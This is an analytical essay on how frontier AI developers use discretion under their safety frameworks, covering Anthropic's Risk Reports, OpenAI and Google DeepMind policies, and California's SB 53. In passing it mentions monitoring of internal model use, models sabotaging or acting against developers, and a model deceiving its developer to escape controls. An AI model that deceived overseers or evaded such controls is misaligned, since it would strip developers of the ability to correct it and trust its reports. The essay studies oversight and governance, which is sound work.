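# Reporting how AI developers used their safety discretion, in place of detailed rules set in advance

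## Flexible safety frameworks and the idea of explaining decisions afterwards

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. These risks are mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Anthropic published the first framework, called its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such documents, and four more joined later. Twelve have published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

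Most frameworks rest on conditional promises, called if-then commitments. The "if" is a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as monitoring the model's use, limiting access to it, or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. In an invented example, a developer promises that if tests show its model can guide someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology through making a known pathogen, it will not release the model until filters block such requests and the weights are better secured.

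Even that fairly clear sentence leaves a lot to decide. One group of testers may succeed with the model's help while another fails. The filters may stop most attempts and miss a few. A discretionary decision is a safety decision that the framework's text does not settle, so someone at the developer must use judgement. The opposite approach is advance specificity, which means stating beforehand, in terms an outsider can check, what the developer will do under which conditions.

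### Why the texts stay loose

The legitimate reason for leaving safety decisions open is that too little is known to settle them in advance. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, ask how specific the regulation of advanced AI should be, and much of their reasoning also applies to the frameworks that developers write for themselves. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are still young, and that developers are best placed to improve them. Under those conditions, a detailed rule soon goes out of date and encourages box-ticking. A general principle lasts longer, though it gives less certainty and takes more resources to enforce. But they also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so they support this flexibility only if regulators and third parties closely watch how developers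 apply the principles. They expect the rules to become more detailed over time.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, makes a more practical case in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks it is fair to worry that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning. But he argues that AI changes fast, and that a binding promise can commit a developer to measures that turn out not to help safety and can make it harder to put resources where they are needed.

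The same uncertainty can support the opposite conclusion, that if dangerous capabilities may arrive unexpectedly, developers should name the safeguards before they need them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that older high-risk industries improved their practice by learning from accidents, whereas some harms from AI could be irreversible or global. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a developer can be unsure which test best reveals a capability and still state what it would do if it found that capability.

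Developers also have a less respectable reason to keep their frameworks vague now that frameworks have legal force. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Writing "we may consider pausing" instead of "we will pause" makes a commitment much harder to break, and a lawyer who reads the draft will see that. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create liability, but argue that this is part of the accountability frameworks are meant to provide.

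It is hard to tell how much this motive has shaped real frameworks, but they have certainly loosened. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions, and 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. The exact share is uncertain because Zhu counted a commitment that tightened in one respect and loosened in another as weakened, and used a language model for the first pass of coding, with no independent human coder to check the results. Individual cases are clearer. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind loosened parts of its framework that September. Both revisions came before the governor of California signed SB 53, so the fine cannot be the whole explanation. But the bill was already public,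 and companies can dislike being held to their commitments even without a law.

### What an assessment of twelve frameworks found

At SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, Stelling and colleagues assessed what the twelve published frameworks commit each company to do. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The researchers scored each company on each criterion, 780 scores in all, from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), with supporting quotations and reasons. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three headings and another scored governance, and two colleagues then reviewed everything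 for consistency.

The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A hypothetical company that combined the best existing practice on each criterion scored 54%. At least one company had already written down each of these practices, so the gap between 18% and 54% is hard to explain by technical immaturity alone. The clearest example is governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best was 75%. In risk analysis, the combined best was only 39%, which suggests that the methods themselves may be missing.

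These scores rate documents, so a company can score well on promises it doesn't keep, and a careful company can score badly because its framework is thin. Frameworks also earn marks for describing a process, whether or not the process is good, so a company can get credit for defining a threshold that is far too high. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious for such a young field, so the differences between companies matter more than the low absolute scores. SaferAI had helped G42, which finished third, write its framework. Anthropic's leading score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

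On discretion, the wording at particular points matters more than the totals. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for the most serious step, pausing development. Executives usually have final authority. OpenAI writes that "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", and Anthropic's version 2.2 left the ultimate determination to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Companies often promise to develop safeguards later when they could have specified them. Several measure risk against what competitors do, so if one company lowers its standard, the baseline for the others falls too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has responded that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage when rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

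Ten of the twelve companies did, however, score 50% or more for having a defined protocol for go/no-go decisions, the strongest part of their decision-making. Developers have been fairly willing to describe a procedure but much less willing to say what result would oblige them to stop. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks suit internal learning about risk management better than outside scrutiny, but leave open which purpose frameworks should serve.

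### Explaining the decision afterwards

One proposal accepts this state of affairs and asks for something in return. The developer keeps its freedom to decide, and after each discretionary decision it discloses what it decided and why. An obligation or pledge to do this is an explanation duty. In its simplest form it would cover five kinds of decision, which the frameworks in Stelling and colleagues' study illustrate:

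- The developer does not apply a threshold. Meta's threshold takes effect only if a model "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta judges what is unique.
- The developer judges a safeguard sufficient. In version 3.0 of its framework Google DeepMind wrote that its safety cases, structured arguments that a model is acceptably safe, "may be updated if deemed necessary". Leaving one unchanged is therefore also a judgement.
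- The developer interprets an unclear clause. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Version 3.0 referred to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and someone has to say what is substantial.
- The leadership overrides or bypasses its advisers. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews evidence and makes recommendations, but its leaders can decide without the group's participation.
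- The developer relaxes a requirement because of competitors. Anthropic's version 2.2 allowed this where rivals lacked equivalent safeguards, on the ground that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it used the clause, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems and to press the US government for regulation, which is already a modest explanation duty.

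A deviation is conduct that departs from what a framework, code or earlier report said would happen. For example, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. (A model card, or system card, is a document published with a model that reports its tests, risks and safeguards.) A duty to report deviations would have covered the missing card. It would probably have missed another episode involving Grok 4, which Stelling and colleagues also describe. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, Grok 4 exceeded them on cyber evaluations, and the final framework, released in August, no longer included them. What gets reported therefore depends heavily on the trigger, the event or type of decision that makes a report due. If only deviations trigger a report, the developer with the loosest commitments has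 the least to explain.

Whether such reports would amount to accountability depends on what the word means. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined it narrowly, because in debates about the European Union it had come to mean almost any kind of good governance. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

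Some scholars hold that reporting, justification and debate are enough without the last element. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, since otherwise the actor is only providing information. He accepts a wide range of consequences, from fines and vetoes to a ruined public image, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. The actor can also place the obligation to explain on itself, as with a voluntary audit.

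Disclosure meets only the first part of this standard. A developer that posts its reasons on its website has informed the public, but nobody in particular is entitled to question it further, and it need not face any consequences if its reasons are poor. When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy that February, it promised new measures to increase "the transparency and accountability of our decision-making". These include Risk Reports, which are periodic public accounts of the risks of its models and its reasons for proceeding. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes the gain in transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside checks remain few across the industry, partly because public information is scarce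 and there are no standardised external audits.

Simple disclosure could still lead journalists, customers and employees to question the developer. Bovens's definition allows for this, since a journalist can be a forum and bad publicity can be a consequence. But he also requires the actor to address its explanation to a specific forum, and a reporter who has only the developer's own summary of its tests would struggle to dispute it. A published explanation can become part of an accountability relationship once someone with access and some leverage questions the developer about it.

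The best-known regime built on explanations comes from corporate governance. The Cadbury Report, a 1992 British report on company boards and financial reporting, gave rise to "comply or explain", under which a listed company either follows the provisions of a code or states publicly why it did not. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and other countries use versions of this approach. The rationale is that no single set of rules fits every company, and that investors can judge the explanations and sell their shares if they are unconvinced. In practice, many explanations have been perfunctory. European AI regulation has a similar provision. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* quotes official guidelines under which providers outside the EU's code of practice are expected to explain their own measures. But a company under a Cadbury-style code explains its departures from a standard written by others,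 whereas an AI developer writes its own framework and so controls how much there is to depart from. Most of the people a failed safeguard would harm are also not shareholders, so they cannot respond to a poor explanation by selling.

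## Company policies that promise explanations in place of fixed commitments

Anthropic has made the fullest attempt so far to replace advance promises with explanations. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and revised the new text four times in the next five months. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July. It was apparently still in force on 12 November, when the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) linked to it as the company's policy.

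In the policy, Anthropic sets out what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, but says it cannot promise to do all of this alone. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic does most of its explaining in the Risk Reports. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic addresses legal requirements, such as California's, in separate documents.

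### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, it assesses the company's models and conduct as of a chosen day, the coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The report covers every model that the public can use on that day. It also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use if Anthropic has judged that they pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either because they might act against their developers' wishes in a high-stakes setting or because they might automate AI research. It always covers an internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy.

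The policy calls for an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly. System cards count as public analyses, so the new model's own card can probably meet this requirement. The second is a finding that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those already analysed. Anthropic then has 30 days from the finding to publish, but the policy sets no deadline for reaching a finding.

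In a report, Anthropic first describes which threats it assesses and why, how its models did in internal and external tests, and which safeguards are in place and how well they work. For each threat, it must then estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and discuss whether its models have crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the standard it recommends to the industry. Finally, it must assess the overall risk and explain whether, and why, it believes the benefits justify that risk.

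This last step, the risk-benefit determination, gives Anthropic the most freedom. The policy sets no numerical limit on risk and doesn't list which benefits count. Except in two situations that depend on what competitors are doing, it doesn't specify a level of risk at which Anthropic must stop. The company could conclude that its models pose a significant risk and still go ahead, as long as it admits the risk and gives its reasons.

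The requirements are stricter when those reasons involve competitors. Anthropic may judge that industry-wide AI risk is high but argue that its own models add little to it because similar ones exist elsewhere. It must then compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

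Internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, normally receive the report and the internal feedback only after this approval. If the argument about competitors plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report too. The public explanation will usually come after the decision to deploy, because it covers models already in use on the coverage date.

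Anthropic can redact the public version of a report for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property or privacy, or to avoid publishing something dangerous, among other reasons. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be very general. At least 200 employees see the full text. Until July, all staff with regular clearance saw it. Outside review is required in two cases: when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions, and when the Trust asks for a review. A review requested by the Trust may stay private.

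### Departing from the last report

Anthropic also promises that, for the safeguards each report describes, it will either keep its later practice in line with the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report. It can therefore depart from the description without breaking the policy, as long as it reports any noteworthy departure. Anthropic adds that it should make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk, but it does not extend this to temporary changes.

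One advantage of this arrangement is that a description of actual practice is a better standard for judging a company's conduct than a loosely worded framework. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a detailed appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models, covering automated checks, classifiers that block certain actions, and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach). If Anthropic switched off one of those checks for a month, employees and any outside reviewer could compare that with the appendix. But a less detailed report, like a loose framework, would leave less to deviate from.

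Anthropic also decides which deviations are noteworthy. The policy gives no criteria for this, such as how long a safeguard was off or how many models it covered. Suppose a monitoring system fails for two days while researchers are using a new model internally. If Anthropic considers the failure minor, the public will not learn that it happened or that Anthropic classified it as minor.

Even a reported deviation can take months to become public. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 1 March with a coverage date of 30 January, and a safeguard fails on 31 January. Anthropic may include the failure in that report, but it does not promise to be complete about anything after the coverage date. The next report can come as late as 1 September, seven months after the failure.

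Anthropic must also review some decisions to start using a model internally. If such a decision falls between two reports and would otherwise escape review, the company must later explain how it decided and whether the decision still "appear[s] reasonable in light of any noteworthy new information". It is unusual for a company to promise to judge its own decisions with hindsight. However, the duty covers only models within the scope of a Risk Report, and Anthropic again determines what new information matters.

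The duties of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", approving relevant development and deployment decisions, and receiving reports that someone has broken the policy. The same person can therefore interpret an unclear clause, approve a deployment on that interpretation, and then help approve the public account of it. However, employees can complain to an executive who does not report to the officer, and at least one director receives any complaint about the officer's conduct. About once a year, an outside party also reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were good.

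The policy requires more explanation for some of the five kinds of discretionary decision than for others. Each report must discuss thresholds and the effectiveness of safeguards, and reasoning about competitors needs the longest explanation. But the policy doesn't explicitly require Anthropic to publish the officer's interpretations. If the leadership rejects advice from its own experts, the internal feedback goes to the board and the Trust, but Anthropic doesn't have to publish it.

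Anthropic has volunteered such explanations before. In October 2024, it disclosed four cases in which it had not met the full letter of its first policy. It had finished a round of evaluations three days late, replaced some of the tests that the policy specified, left basic techniques out of some evaluations, and run tests in one domain that were not designed to establish the required safety margin. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. That seems fair for the three-day delay, which many companies would not have disclosed. But in three of the four cases, the remedy included rewriting the policy. For example, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. A developer that controls its own rules can report a deviation and then change the rule so that the same conduct complies.

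### What Anthropic gave up

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. GovAI points out that the promise always had an exception. At first the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened it to cover cases involving rivals without equivalent safeguards.

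Before the rewrite, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if its rivals did not match them. It now begins with more modest safeguards and promises to add stronger ones if its rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic had also committed to protecting model weights against state-level attackers, a standard the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4, but now lists this only as a recommendation for the industry. The old policy set out safeguards for two levels of capability beyond current models, though Anthropic never clearly defined the higher standard. The new policy covers only the next level.

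Anthropic also dropped a duty to build a safety argument. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to develop an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model with goals of its own and showed how the company had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like, and it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, it removed both the threshold and the duty. Work on the rewrite had begun long before, so the timing does not show that Anthropic was trying to escape the duty. But the policy relies on Anthropic's reasoning, and it now requires less of that reasoning at a level of capability that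 Anthropic thought was near.

In the same revision, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the risks its policy covers. GovAI found no explanation in the new policy and guessed that Anthropic now considers these risks unlikely to lead to catastrophe. If developers are to account for how they use their discretion, they should surely explain a decision to drop a whole category of risk.

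Anthropic still makes some firm promises. It will keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its competitors do. It will also delay development if it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

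The Roadmap also sets some specific goals in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of being able, by 1 January 2027, to find ways round its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. Outsiders could see the goal and the date in advance, which is more than a Risk Report offers, though Anthropic both set the target and judged whether it had met it.

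### The case for the rewrite and the objections to it

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, worked with METR in 2023 to develop the original idea of such policies. He thinks the old policy worked where its goal was difficult but reachable. Anthropic's promise to make its models resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) led many busy teams to cooperate on filters against weapons misuse. He doubts they would have done as much without the promise.

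Many people understood the next set of safeguards to require protecting model weights against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities that would require those safeguards within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or accepting restrictions with much the same effect. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

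Karnofsky also argues that fixed thresholds assumed clearer evidence than developers get. Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of weapons misuse was low. Nine months later, after considerable work that included a randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that if one company stopped on evidence like that, most people would see it as raising a false alarm.

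Anthropic's defenders also argue that if crossing a threshold forces a company to pause, the company has an incentive to deny that it has crossed, which makes its public account of the risk less reliable. GovAI reports this as one of Anthropic's justifications. The argument is plausible, although outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's account of its own incentives. The drawback is that removing the required pause makes an honest answer easier to give partly by making less depend on the answer.

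GovAI at first reacted negatively to the rewrite but viewed it more favourably after closer study. In its view, Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and either fallen behind its rivals or relied on the exception, which would have encouraged the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Openly dropping the commitment seemed better to GovAI than either option. GovAI also valued the Risk Reports for covering internal models and explaining decisions to proceed, which no other leading developer then did in a structured way.

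GovAI's main worry was that, without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. The commitment had put the company's reputation at stake, and GovAI did not expect the same reaction to a report that admitted unacceptable risks but still justified deployment. It also objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. The company could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, for instance, or board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability. Anthropic replied that there are no established organisations to carry out this kind of outside review. In April, however, it allowed the Trust to request an external review and approve the reviewers, which partly meets the objection.

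GovAI also thought that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since done more of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes legislation with risk assessments, audits, evaluators embedded in companies, and limits on the speed of AI development.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticizes the rewrite more harshly. He charges that it abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk, and that the separate document Anthropic wrote for legal compliance contains nothing binding on internal deployments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, sets out Calvin's charges and Amodei's response. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.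 He thinks a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires.

In his general defence, Amodei listed decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, including supporting SB 53, aggressively filtering biological content, delaying the Mythos model and publishing extensive safety reports. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions involved sacrifices, although he suspects that circumstances forced some of them. The list is decent evidence that Anthropic sometimes uses its freedom well. It does not resolve the concern about commitments, because outsiders cannot use a good record to hold the company to any particular decision in the future.

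The same is true of Anthropic's latest delay. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted article that quotes the announcement, adds that no safety incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic chose to wait even though it had dropped its pause commitment, but it based that decision on its own view of what was enough, and it will decide when to resume in the same way.

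### How a threshold decision became public

The threshold for automated AI research was a hard test of the new rules. Under Anthropic's definition, a company-wide doubling in the pace of AI progress can meet the threshold if the automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. At a doubled pace, one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. For example, if a normal year multiplies the effective resources behind a model by 9, a year at double the pace multiplies them by 9 × 9, or 81. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

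Anthropic adjusted this definition twice after February. In April it clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases where AI speeds up the work but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace does not rise. It published its reasons for both changes, as a duty to explain would require, and acknowledged that the threshold had been hard to apply.

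In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The outside reviewers in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had decided the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The disclosure was in an amendment to its prospectus, the document a company files for investors before selling shares to the public. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A system card dated 9 November had stated that Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about this.

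Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall pace. But no rule in the policy clearly required Anthropic to explain the statement about pace promptly. The policy's off-cycle analyses depend on a particular model's release or risks, and this decision rested on a forecast about models that did not exist yet. The next regular Risk Report could come as late as February 2027, but ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced on 5 November that the company planned to report within weeks on where it stood against its policy.

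The episode gives some support to the argument that companies are more willing to declare a threshold crossed when the consequences are lighter. Anthropic declared one crossed based on what it expected, without waiting for proof, and its policy then called for better monitoring, security research and reporting, but no automatic pause. However, a company about to sell shares also has strong legal reasons to tell investors about such a decision, whatever its safety policy requires. In the filing, Anthropic gave investors its conclusion but did not specify which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

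### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's best-known promise of this kind covers lowering its safeguards in response to a competitor. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allows this if the competitor releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger. More generally, OpenAI promises to publish, with each major release, test results and its reasons for deploying the model.

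Anthropic's rule for reasoning about competitors requires a longer explanation and approval from its board and the Trust. OpenAI's clause is shorter, but it also limits the decision itself by requiring OpenAI to remain more protective than the competitor whose conduct it cites. Outsiders can test whether OpenAI meets that requirement if it shares enough about both companies' safeguards.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform government authorities if a model reached one of its thresholds and posed a material, unmitigated risk to public safety. The information might include test results and plans for reducing the risk. A government can ask further questions and act on the answers, so it can hold the company to account better than the readers of a website can. But Google DeepMind would itself decide whether the risk was unmitigated,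 and it stated only an aim to share the information where this would help the development of safe AI.

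## What the law already requires developers to explain

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made these promises voluntarily and can withdraw them. California, New York and the European Union now have rules requiring large developers to explain some of their safety decisions. The two American laws mainly require developers to report what they did and what they found. The EU rules also require them to explain why they considered the remaining risk acceptable.

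### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its safety duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

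The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers incidents where the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

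Most of the explanation duties are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, reproduced on Public.law. A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework on ten topics. These include how it defines and assesses thresholds, how it reviews its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The developer chooses what to promise on each topic. Legislative staff wrote in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

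A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This is the law's clearest requirement to give reasons, but the section does not define "material" or specify what a justification must contain. A developer could perhaps comply with one sentence about new evidence.

The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. In this report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card with this information is enough. The report does not have to explain why the developer judged the remaining risk acceptable, although many system cards discuss this anyway.

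A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to the Committee, but the final law keeps the summaries confidential. As worded, the duty covers only assessments that the developer has carried out, and how often and how thoroughly it assesses internal use depends largely on its own framework.

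Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law therefore requires developers to explain why they withheld information about a safeguard, but not why they judged the safeguard good enough.

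SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Most of these are events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, but they also include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If a developer waives a safeguard and nothing goes wrong, it has no incident to report.

A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer also may not mislead people about its compliance with its framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim would not be exempt. This rule gives readers some reason to trust published explanations, but it may also lead cautious lawyers to recommend shorter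 ones.

Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. It applies when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The Committee records that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. For any company large enough to face the penalty, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and the publicity might cost more than the fine, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a major release decision.

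### Changing the text and interpreting it

SB 53 requires a developer to publicly justify material modifications to its framework, but this duty does not clearly cover changes in how the developer interprets the text. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model gives "substantial help" to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. If the developer replaces "substantial help" with "help that at least doubles the chance of success", it has probably made a material modification. If it keeps the original wording but tells its evaluators to apply the doubling test, the same models will trigger the stronger safeguards, but the developer may not have to justify the change.

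The new interpretation might still become public. The transparency report must summarise the assessment's results, so an attentive reader could notice that a model seemed to help novices but did not trigger the safeguards. The Attorney General could also argue that an interpretation was so strained that the developer had failed to comply with its framework. But both depend on an outsider noticing the problem and then reconstructing a decision that the developer never had to describe. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, the company and its critics disagreed about how to interpret its framework.

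The law also gives developers little reason to disclose that they have broken their frameworks. A large developer that breaks its framework violates the law even if it publishes an explanation, unlike a company under a comply-or-explain code, and section 22757.12 imposes no general duty to report the breach. An explanation would mainly serve as evidence against the developer. A developer that expects trouble meeting a commitment would do better to amend it beforehand and publish a justification. Its lawyers would prefer to find a reading of the commitment under which it already complies.

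Critics have focused on the lack of checking. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions" when catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. The complaint is sound, though slightly unfair, since developers must also follow their frameworks and summarise the results of their assessments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

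Supporters regard the law as a first step. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies gain the means to check their claims. According to the Carnegie report, California still has to settle how detailed the frameworks should be. That decision will affect the interpretation gap, because a developer with a detailed framework has less room to change its practice without changing the text.

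### Anthropic's two frameworks

SB 53 binds a developer to its "frontier AI framework", but a developer can also have other safety policies. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect its view of best practice, even where this "goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

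The two documents do not cover the same risks. Under the compliance framework, Anthropic's Transparency Hub (updated in July 2026) lists cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Under the voluntary policy, it lists chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key domains such as AI development. Anthropic was therefore applying the voluntary policy when it decided in November that its pace of progress had met the threshold for automated research.

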